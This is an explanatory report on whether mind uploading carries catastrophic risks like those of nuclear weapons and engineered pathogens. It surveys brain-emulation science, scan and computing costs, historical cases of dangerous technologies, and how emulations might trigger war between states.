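# Whether mind uploading carries catastrophic risks comparable to those of other powerful technologies

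## What brain emulation is and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software would reproduce the structure and activity of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Each running copy is an emulation, which some authors call an "em" or "upload". Mind uploading means making an emulation of a person, usually in the hope that the person survives in it. No one has yet emulated a human or animal brain, but writers already disagree about whether the technology would carry catastrophic risks comparable to those of nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers much of this disagreement. Digital people would neither age nor die, so they could keep one set of values, or a tyranny, in place for a very long time. Even before any emulation exists, the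 research might teach engineers enough about the brain to build a less safe kind of brain-like AI. Some people instead see emulation as a protection, because an emulation would probably inherit human motives and might be easier to understand than other AI. Others doubt that the technology will arrive in time to matter.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would fare) and probability. A global risk threatens all of humankind. He calls it endurable if humanity could recover or learn to cope, as it could after a world war with conventional weapons, and terminal if it would kill its victims or permanently cripple them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what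 it could become. This report uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely to mean any risk of death or ruin on the scale of civilisation, including existential risks and the worst of the endurable ones.

Bostrom counts a future in which humanity survives but can never fulfil its potential as an existential risk, but not a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole would keep its prospects. By that standard, a permanent dictatorship run by copies of one person could be existential even if nobody died, while a war over emulation that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

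Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but he still classes it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could rule it out. A technology that exists only in theory can carry risk in the same sense.

### Emulation and simulation

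*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest recent survey of the science, sharply distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but when a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. This difference matters for risk because most arguments about uploaded people assume that a copy would choose as the original would, including in situations the original never faced.

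The same paper calls a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. A working model of a smaller part or function is a partial emulation.

Emulating a brain requires knowing how that specific brain is wired, as well as the general rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience. The rules are needed to turn a wiring diagram into a working emulation, but without the diagram, an engineer could at best build a generic brain rather than a copy of any individual's.

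### Scanning one brain's structure

Scanning aims to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses where they pass signals to each other. Tracing these connections requires a microscope that can resolve details of roughly 20 nanometres. Every method that does this over a large volume works on dead tissue. In the standard method, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron through the stack. People then correct the software's mistakes, which has been the most expensive step by far.

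In expansion microscopy, a newer route, technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells, in some protocols to about twenty times the original size, so that a light microscope can pick out synapses. The method can also preserve labels on particular proteins, whereas an electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry, which partly determines how strongly the synapse acts. The brain still has to be dead and chemically treated.

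Physical limits prevent current methods from doing this to a living person. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can make out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron will never be feasible. With present methods, uploading a person would therefore mean destroying the brain and inferring the copy's behaviour from the dead tissue.

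### Learning how neurons respond and change

The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming current, lets some of it leak away, fires when the total passes a threshold and then resets. Simulating one millisecond takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations. More detailed models track the separate channels through which sodium and potassium cross the cell membrane, and some divide the neuron into several compartments, because a branch can compute something on its own. These models can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs.

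Neurons also change. Over milliseconds to seconds, a busy synapse grows weaker or stronger and then recovers. Other changes last for hours or days, and most neuroscientists think that learning and long-term memory depend on them. Over longer periods, the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. A model with fixed connections can react to a stimulus and sustain a pattern of activity for a while, but when the activity dies down, the model is exactly as it was before. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of computing needs leave out long-term change and so describe emulations that could not form new memories. Such an emulation would be of little use as a worker or strategist on tasks longer than a few minutes. Most arguments that emulation is dangerous, and most that it is protective, therefore depend on someone also solving the harder problem of emulating long-term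 change.

Evidence is mixed on whether the brain's structure reveals its function. One team recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. In the worm *C. elegans*, another team activated neurons in the head with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The flow often differed from what the wiring diagram would suggest, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The rules governing long-term changes in synapses are even harder to determine, because a destructive scan records each synapse at only one moment. If an emulation got these rules slightly wrong, it might seem right at first and then drift away from the person, much as sleep loss or a long course of a drug can alter how someone learns and feels.

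### Worms, flies, mice and humans

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table gives their account of how much of each nervous system researchers had mapped and recorded as of September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Recording in living animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten individuals | About half the neurons at once |
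| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing still under correction | About 80% of the brain, more slowly than neurons fire |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete female brain and male central nervous system | Whole brain, too coarsely to separate every neuron |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe, during surgery |

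Research on the worm C. elegans gives little support to the idea that a wiring diagram is enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues treat as a significant advance, covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and drives a simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the zigzag crawl by which a worm steers towards a chemical, but little else, whereas a real worm also learns which smells go with food. The builders adjusted the model's synapses until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. Quite different synapse settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance does not show that the model's settings match the worm's. A separate group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict brain activity, without modelling the underlying biology. The predictions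 stayed accurate for about 20 seconds, and the trend in the results implies that predictions nine times as long would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. A team led by Philip Shiu built a model in 2024 from the connectome of an adult fly, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The neurons are of the simplest leaky kind, and the team tuned a single number, the overall strength of all synapses, against what biologists already knew about how flies respond to sugar. They then activated taste neurons, and neurons that sense touch on the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. That is good evidence that wiring and crude neurons can account for short reflexes. It tells us little about anything longer, because the model's neurons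 are silent until someone stimulates them and its synapses do not learn. The model also leaves out most of the chemical signals that shift a fly from one state to another. (Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 survey and holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company.)

Demonstrations of simulated flies with bodies need more cautious interpretation than they usually get. The most lifelike fly in the survey walks, turns and flies in a physics engine, but its controller is an artificial neural network trained on recorded fly movements. Another follows a second fly using a visual system modelled on the connectome, but the rest of its control is much simpler. Judging any such demonstration, including a company's, requires knowing which movements come from the mapped wiring and which come from a controller that someone trained or wrote by hand, and a video of a walking fly cannot show this.

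Models of the mouse brain still cover only individual regions. The Allen Institute's model of one column of visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons inside a ring of 179,000 simpler ones. It reproduced several features of real recordings, but in a later comparison it failed to match them on a different measure until researchers adjusted its connections.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It has the right number of neurons but very little of a particular brain's structure, since the wiring came from MRI scans divided into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would hold some two million neurons on average. According to Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the survey, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team also had to cut the synapses per neuron to a fifth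 or a tenth of the real number, and the run covered about five minutes of brain time at roughly 1/120th of normal speed. The model's activity correlated well with brain scans, but the team had tuned it to brain scans. Schons thinks any viable emulation must have a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

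### The cost of a human scan

The human brain has 86 billion neurons. A common working figure for its synapses is about 170 trillion, but this number is uncertain. It is close to a published estimate for the neocortex alone (164 trillion, give or take 17 percent), and Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain.

Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain range from a few billion dollars into the trillions, depending mainly on how fast the microscopes are and how much correction people must do by hand. Recent zebrafish work cost about $100 per neuron from start to finish, which would come to $8.6 trillion for a human brain. If software did nearly all the correcting, imaging would be the main cost. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and one 2026 estimate puts the cost of that approach at about $100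 billion.

Such estimates can change quickly, as those for the mouse show. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human correction, and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough. He credits expansion microscopy, protein tags that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google tool that checks the tracing automatically. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so even his figure implies a cost of about $240 billion for a human connectome if the cost per unit of volume stays the same.

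The low estimates assume a microscope that nobody has built. The best expansion method for tracing dense wiring took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. A different microscope collects data 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its resolution is currently more than ten times too coarse. If it could keep that speed at the finer resolution, 16,000 of them could image a human brain in a year, and the microscopes would cost $3–4 billion. That figure excludes staff, chemicals and storage (the raw images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes), and each extra round of staining to read more proteins would add to the imaging time.

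### Computing needs

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. The range is wide because the requirement depends on which biological details matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues say this uncertainty remains. Their reference model uses neurons with five compartments and synapses that show short-term change. Modelling a human brain this way would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips when they wrote.

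A 2026 estimate based on the same kind of neuron is that running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, each being the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Updating everything at every time step would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, almost all of them for synapses. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 per second on this kind of work, so about 200,000 chips would be needed. But most synapses are idle at any given moment, and software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives reduces the arithmetic so much that memory becomes the limit. The current state of all the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes.

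Holding 3 petabytes in chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would take 37,500 chips, which is near the top of the range. The low end of 10,000 chips would leave about five bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, so it assumes that each synapse can be stored in much less memory. The whole range rises about sixfold if the true number of synapses is nearer 1,000 trillion, and it also rises if each neuron is modeled with more compartments. The estimate also assumes software that can update synapses on demand, which most tools for simulating brains on graphics processors cannot yet do. The Fudan run, which used older chips and far fewer synapses, was at best 65 times slower than a living brain.

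### What people could do with an emulation

An emulation would be a program with a few petabytes of data, and the arguments about its dangers and uses mostly start from the fact that people could copy it and speed it up. One scan of a skilled person could yield any number of workers, all with the same memories up to the moment of copying, although each copy would need its own chips to run. The possible speedup is limited. A standard simulation updates the brain every tenth of a millisecond, so at ten times normal speed thousands of chips would have to finish each step and exchange results within ten microseconds. With the connections between chips available in 2026, about five times normal speed looks feasible, but a hundred times does not, because a single message across the network would use up the whole step.

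An operator could pause an emulation and resume it later, or return it to an earlier state and run it again. Editing would be possible in principle, since every connection is a number in a file, but deliberately changing a particular memory or loyalty would require an understanding of the brain that nobody has. A thief could copy an emulation and leave the original in place, so the owner might not notice. Sending 3 petabytes at ten gigabits per second would take about four weeks, and the thief would then need a data centre to run the copy. Deleting an emulation would be as easy as deleting any other file, and whether that would amount to killing someone depends on whether emulations are conscious.

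## Historical cases cited for the danger of powerful technologies

Emulation does not exist yet, so it has no safety record to study. One alternative is to reason from technologies that do exist. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Technologies that greatly increased human power have brought means of mass destruction.
2. Emulation would greatly increase human power.
3. So people should expect emulation to bring means of mass destruction.

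The science fiction writer Nigel Seel has made a similar argument about uploading. Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, quotes his warning that "every technological advance has its dark side". Seel's examples are imagined cases of murder, torture and blackmail, but nearly every technology has helped someone commit a crime, and that is no reason to expect mass death. The first premise is also false if it covers every technology, since anaesthetics and the telephone gave people great new powers without giving anyone a way to destroy a city. A better version of the argument has to explain why a powerful technology would also make mass destruction possible.

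### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

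Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In that world, secrecy would have failed sooner or later because other physicists would have had the same idea. Banning the materials would have meant giving up glass and electricity. Among the many people able to build a bomb, some would have used one out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

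Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll is well short of extinction, but as a share of population it is more than twice that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

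Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who causes the damage and why:

- In Type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. A small atomic bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions would.
- In Type 2a, states or other powerful actors gain a strong incentive to do something devastating, for example because whoever launches nuclear missiles first would escape retaliation.
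- In Type 2b, a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the climate several times as much as they really do.
- In Type 0, everyone acts responsibly and cooperates, but the technology has a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe.

None of Bostrom's worked examples concerns uploading. The closest is a footnote about a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. He classes this as Type 2a.

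In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) suggests that power and destruction go together because people who learn to control a system well enough to improve it can often use the same control to make things worse. Someone who understands how viruses evade the immune system can design a better gene therapy or a worse disease. Quantum mechanics underlies both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the dangers. Nielsen presents this as a rule of thumb, and says that whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm is an empirical question about the universe.

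With this addition, the argument from history no longer depends on every powerful technology being dangerous. Research sometimes uncovers unexpected destructive capabilities, and nobody can reliably predict which research will do so. Many fast-running copies of a skilled scientist would make discoveries of all kinds sooner. Defences often depend on laws and institutions, which change more slowly than technology. Emulation would therefore raise the chance that someone finds a way to devastate civilisation before anyone can guard against it.

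Nielsen writes that his concerns about superintelligent AI also apply to uploads and brain-computer interfaces, because enhancing people could speed up a technology race that is already out of control. But he does not know whether enhancement would make the underlying problem better or worse.

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis has no deadline, so no period of safety could refute it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a range. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and points to the dangers of relying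 too heavily on governance.

### The atomic bomb

Bostrom and Nielsen both use the atomic bomb in arguments about technology in general. One of Nielsen's examples is Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, who reportedly said, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. Nielsen argues that a real danger can look absurd to a well-informed person who lacks the relevant science.

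The record broadly supports the story. Contributors to a message-board thread, *Atomic Bomb Quote from an Admiral*, trace the line to Truman's memoirs, so the wording is Truman's recollection. They disagree about how long Leahy's doubt lasted. One mentions a bet Leahy made with King George VI on 2 August 1945, more than two weeks after the first successful test. Another, who says he researched Leahy in the archives, thinks stories of doubt after the test are post-war inventions. Leahy did admit the mistake, and in a passage on the quotation site Quotewise he blames his "original error" on long experience with naval explosives.

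Experience with chemical explosives is little help in judging nuclear fission, so Leahy's error is weak evidence that experts overlook dangers in their own fields. Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, is a better example. In a speech, he called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech on the day he thought of the chain reaction.

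But informed people also overestimated the danger. According to *A-BOMBING OF JAPAN WAS NEEDLESS*, a newspaper report on his memoirs, Leahy thought by 1950 that it was a "practical certainty" that enemies would some day attack the United States with atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann, an architect of early US nuclear strategy, is said to have been absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Citing only the sceptics' failed forecasts makes warnings of danger look more reliable than they were.

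The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Before the American bomb was ready, the science administrator Vannevar Bush had warned the US Secretary of War that the American and British monopoly could last no more than three or four years, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*. Bostrom notes that spies helped the Soviet programme, but that without them it would have needed only another year or two. A determined rival with a large industrial base caught up quickly, but smaller states and private groups did not. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group is thought ever to have had one.

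Nielsen's evidence for near-launches is that on at least two occasions one person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Both incidents happened, but nobody can know whether either man prevented a full-scale exchange. A torpedo fired at American ships might not have led to all-out war, and Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to retaliate.

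Scholars disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a list of near-misses, that the two superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, think the probability was very low throughout. Many nuclear strategists credit the missile submarines of the 1960s with making the standoff more stable, because neither side could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a first strike. That belief may have been wrong, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said that for a time the United States knew exactly where every Soviet missile submarine was. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise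 a Soviet launch.

### The Castle Bravo test

In 1954 the United States tested an early thermonuclear bomb, called Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion also split lithium-7, releasing tritium. Bostrom reports that lithium-7 contributed more of the energy than lithium-6. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nielsen writes that the fallout caused many deaths, though the number is in dispute, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people.

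Both authors use the test as an example of danger from technology in general, and the historical record supports this use. The yield fell far outside the designers' error range because that range covered only the uncertainties they had thought of, and repeating a calculation does not correct a false assumption that every repetition shares.

Bostrom and Nielsen each compare this error with the earlier, correct calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The comparison needs some care because physicists had checked whether the atmosphere could ignite and written a report on it, whereas nobody seems to have seriously asked whether lithium-7 would react. In a 1946 version of the report, the physicists still called further work "highly desirable", so they knew that their confidence had limits. The history is evidence that specialists can miss something important, but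 not of how often they miss something that could end the world.

Bostrom imagines that the calculation had left a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ruling it out would have taken ten years. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Any resulting accident would have stemmed from rivalry, and more careful physics alone would not have prevented it.

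### Biological weapons

States have built and used biological weapons. Japan spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Britain and the United States were also interested in such weapons, and Notre Dame Magazine reports that wartime leaders considered dropping an anthrax bomb in Europe if they needed an alternative to the atomic bomb.

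These programmes are good evidence that governments will develop such weapons, even in breach of a treaty. They are much weaker evidence of civilisation-scale destruction, because no state's biological attack or accident has killed nearly as many people as the worst natural pandemics.

Writers who discuss the danger of powerful technology in general rely more on examples of private groups and surprising laboratory results. Both Bostrom and Nielsen cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Nielsen calls the group surprisingly well organised and notes that it injured thousands of people, though the injuries came from sarin, a nerve gas, not a pathogen. Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons but did not manage to use any. Both cases show that some people with money and patience want to commit mass killing, but that in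 the 1990s and early 2000s motive and money were not enough to do so with biological or nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks has an example closer to Castle Bravo. Australian researchers who were modifying mousepox to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the result openly. The virus does not affect people, though some scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The case supports only the limited claims that ordinary research can accidentally produce a much more lethal virus and that scientists can publish such a finding before anyone has decided whether it should be public.

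### Conquest by better-armed societies

Conquest destroyed whole societies, whereas most of the other cases involve destruction that people threatened, attempted or narrowly avoided. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and long-distance warfare were a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He adds that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction. Here too, he is writing about technology in general, not uploading.

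The historical record broadly supports Bostrom's claim about European conquest, but weapons were only part of the cause. In the Americas, diseases such as smallpox killed far more people than guns and swords did. Ships contributed to the conquest by carrying both soldiers and these diseases, which Europeans mostly brought unintentionally. There is much less evidence about the Neanderthals, since no one can observe what happened between them and modern humans, and Bostrom words his claim about them cautiously.

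This case differs from the atomic bomb in that the people who died were not the ones who had the new technology. Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions. His nearest examples are small societies such as Easter Island, where Jared Diamond blamed the islanders' deforestation for a collapse. Archaeologists have since disputed that account. So conquest gives some reason to worry about a large technological gap between groups, even when the technology does not endanger everyone. The size of the gap that emulation would open depends on who gets it first and how soon others follow.

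### Five properties of nuclear weapons and pathogens

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens can both kill on a vast scale, but in different ways. Five properties account for most of the difference.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| How destruction happens | Blast, heat and fallout at each target, perhaps followed by a nuclear winter | An infection that keeps spreading after a single release |
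| What people need to build them | Several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Biological skill, laboratory equipment and information |
| How fast they spread | To a rival superpower in four years, to nine states in seven decades | Knowledge can spread as fast as publication, and disease as fast as people travel |
| What defence exists | Little against an explosion, so states rely on deterrence and control of materials | Vaccines, monitoring and clean air, which may not keep pace |
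| How much warning there is | Years while a state builds its first bomb, minutes once missiles are in flight | Possibly none before the first people fall ill |

Controlling nuclear weapons is possible mainly because the material is scarce. Lack of knowledge was always a weaker barrier. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said publicly in the 1970s that a crude bomb was alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. Energy is not the barrier either. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 to buy as electricity, and that one large American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton, including research and development. Yet the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. The world was lucky that the hard step, producing the material, requires large industrial plants that can be monitored.

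Pathogens have no equivalent step. Bostrom complains that biosecurity rules still focus on physical samples of dangerous microbes, although information and technique are increasingly the greater concern. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of many species. Its builders excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and the finished model was very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks someone could quickly undo this protection by training it further on the missing data.

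A terrorist with one atomic bomb could destroy a city, but it would take hundreds of such people to devastate civilisation. One group might be enough if it released a sufficiently contagious and lethal disease. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a technology able to kill a million people might equally well be able to kill a billion. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction would therefore reduce the risk by much less than half, perhaps by only 5 or 10 percent.

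Nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear explosion, but people can make disease much harder to spread. Nielsen compares this with fire safety, on which the United States spends over $300 billion a year, much of it on materials, building rules and alarms rather than on trying to make matches safe. He thinks societies could secure buildings against disease in a similar way if outbreaks became bad enough. That would take time, and Bostrom fears the world might have only hours or days to respond after someone publishes a simple method for mass killing.

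### How the cases were chosen

Bostrom and Nielsen chose these cases to illustrate a danger, which is reasonable when explaining a concept, but the cases don't show that powerful technologies usually turn out this way. Writers also tend to remember the version of a story that makes the best lesson. Nielsen's essay originally claimed that the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in flight because it had square windows. The accidents were real and metal fatigue contributed to them, but a reader pointed out that the window explanation was a myth, and Nielsen added a correction.

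A fairer sample would include technologies that greatly increased human power without bringing any comparable threat, such as sanitation, vaccination, the telegraph and electric lighting. Bostrom accepts that invention has been overwhelmingly good for people so far. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen sharply in the last two centuries. Other technologies did serious damage without threatening civilisation. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT, and the CFCs that thinned the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs.

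The share of dangerous technologies also depends on how one counts. Suppose someone listed twenty powerful technologies and decided that two of them, nuclear physics and genetic engineering, had brought means of mass destruction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, would give the next technology a (2 + 1)/(20 + 2) chance of doing the same, or about 14 percent. If the same two were on a list of ten, the chance would be 25 percent, and on a list of a hundred, about 3 percent. No list is obviously right, because someone could count quantum mechanics as one dangerous technology or split it into lasers, transistors, medical scanners and bombs, of which only bombs are dangerous. The history is therefore a reason to take the risk from emulation seriously, but not to conclude that emulation will probably bring mass destruction.

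### What survival leaves out of the record

One reply is that the sample is bound to look safe, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to list it. Bostrom makes this point about life on Earth as a whole. Even if intelligent life nearly always died out early, any observers would still find themselves on a planet where it had survived. They would see survival in their past whether the danger was high or low, so they could infer little from it about the future.

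The observation selection effect applies with full force only to disasters that leave no observers. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of humanity, which would leave most people alive to record it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence, at least about dangers that people have faced for a long time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of a war that left most people alive had been a steady 5 percent a year, the probability of avoiding one for that long would have been under 2 percent. At 3 percent a year it would have been about 8 percent, and at 1 percent a year about 44 percent. The record therefore counts against the highest estimates of the risk, but it cannot distinguish a risk of nearly zero from one of 1 percent a year, which would make a war more likely than not within 70 years if it stayed steady.

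Survival so far is even weaker evidence about dangers that no one has discovered. Nielsen considers the argument that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, it would have happened already. He thinks this has some force against dangers that could arise by chance, but not against those that people find through deliberate search. His example is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But a chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a hot spark could set the sand alight, and the burning magnesium would draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide until the fire had spread across the deserts. The planet's long, peaceful history would have given no hint of this danger, because no one had yet known the chemistry needed to start the fire.

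That example supports the argument about faster research, since emulated scientists would search deliberately and quickly. It gives less support to the idea that emulation would itself be a weapon. Nuclear bombs and pathogens harm people directly, whereas an emulation is a program, and the danger would come from what emulations or their owners chose to do or discovered. In that respect, its closest precedents are writing, printing and computers, which helped people build weapons but also most other things.

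Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the possibility that uploads, by thinking faster, would solve problems such as nuclear weapons and global warming before they got out of hand. It also describes a scenario from *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulations, in which uploads might all live in a few giant cities, where a few large bombs could kill them all.

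## How emulations could lead to war between states

Emulations need chips and electricity, but nobody has to raise or educate them. A state that could run them might add scientists, analysts and drone pilots as fast as it could obtain computers, and its rivals would have to decide what to do about it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, look for predictable features of the technology that might make it catastrophic. They conclude that:

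1. The risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary research succeeds.
2. Emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual.
3. It may be safer if people scan brains before they fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Eckersley and Sandberg hold this view less firmly.
4. Much depends on the attack-defence balance in computer security. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states.

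*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* tentatively favours open research, because there are some arguments that owners could keep their computers secure. One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread from the science fiction project Orion's Arm.

These conclusions suggest that a state might go to war because it fears what a rival's emulations will soon be able to do, or because it hopes to seize the rival's computers.

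### Striking before a rival's emulations multiply

A country that wants more engineers today has to wait about two decades for them to grow up and train. Hanson (2012) argues in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that this shortage of people holds back the whole economy, since factories can make machines quickly but not workers. If people could copy workers, he thinks the world economy might double every month or even every week, instead of every 15 years.

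Suppose two equal states adopt emulation, one six months before the other, and each then doubles its output every month. The leader will be 64 times as strong as its rival when the rival starts, and that ratio will stay the same. The lead is much smaller if emulations can multiply only as fast as factories make chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.5 times as strong. Hanson's growth rates are also a poor guide to the first months, because he was describing a competitive economy after the transition had settled down.

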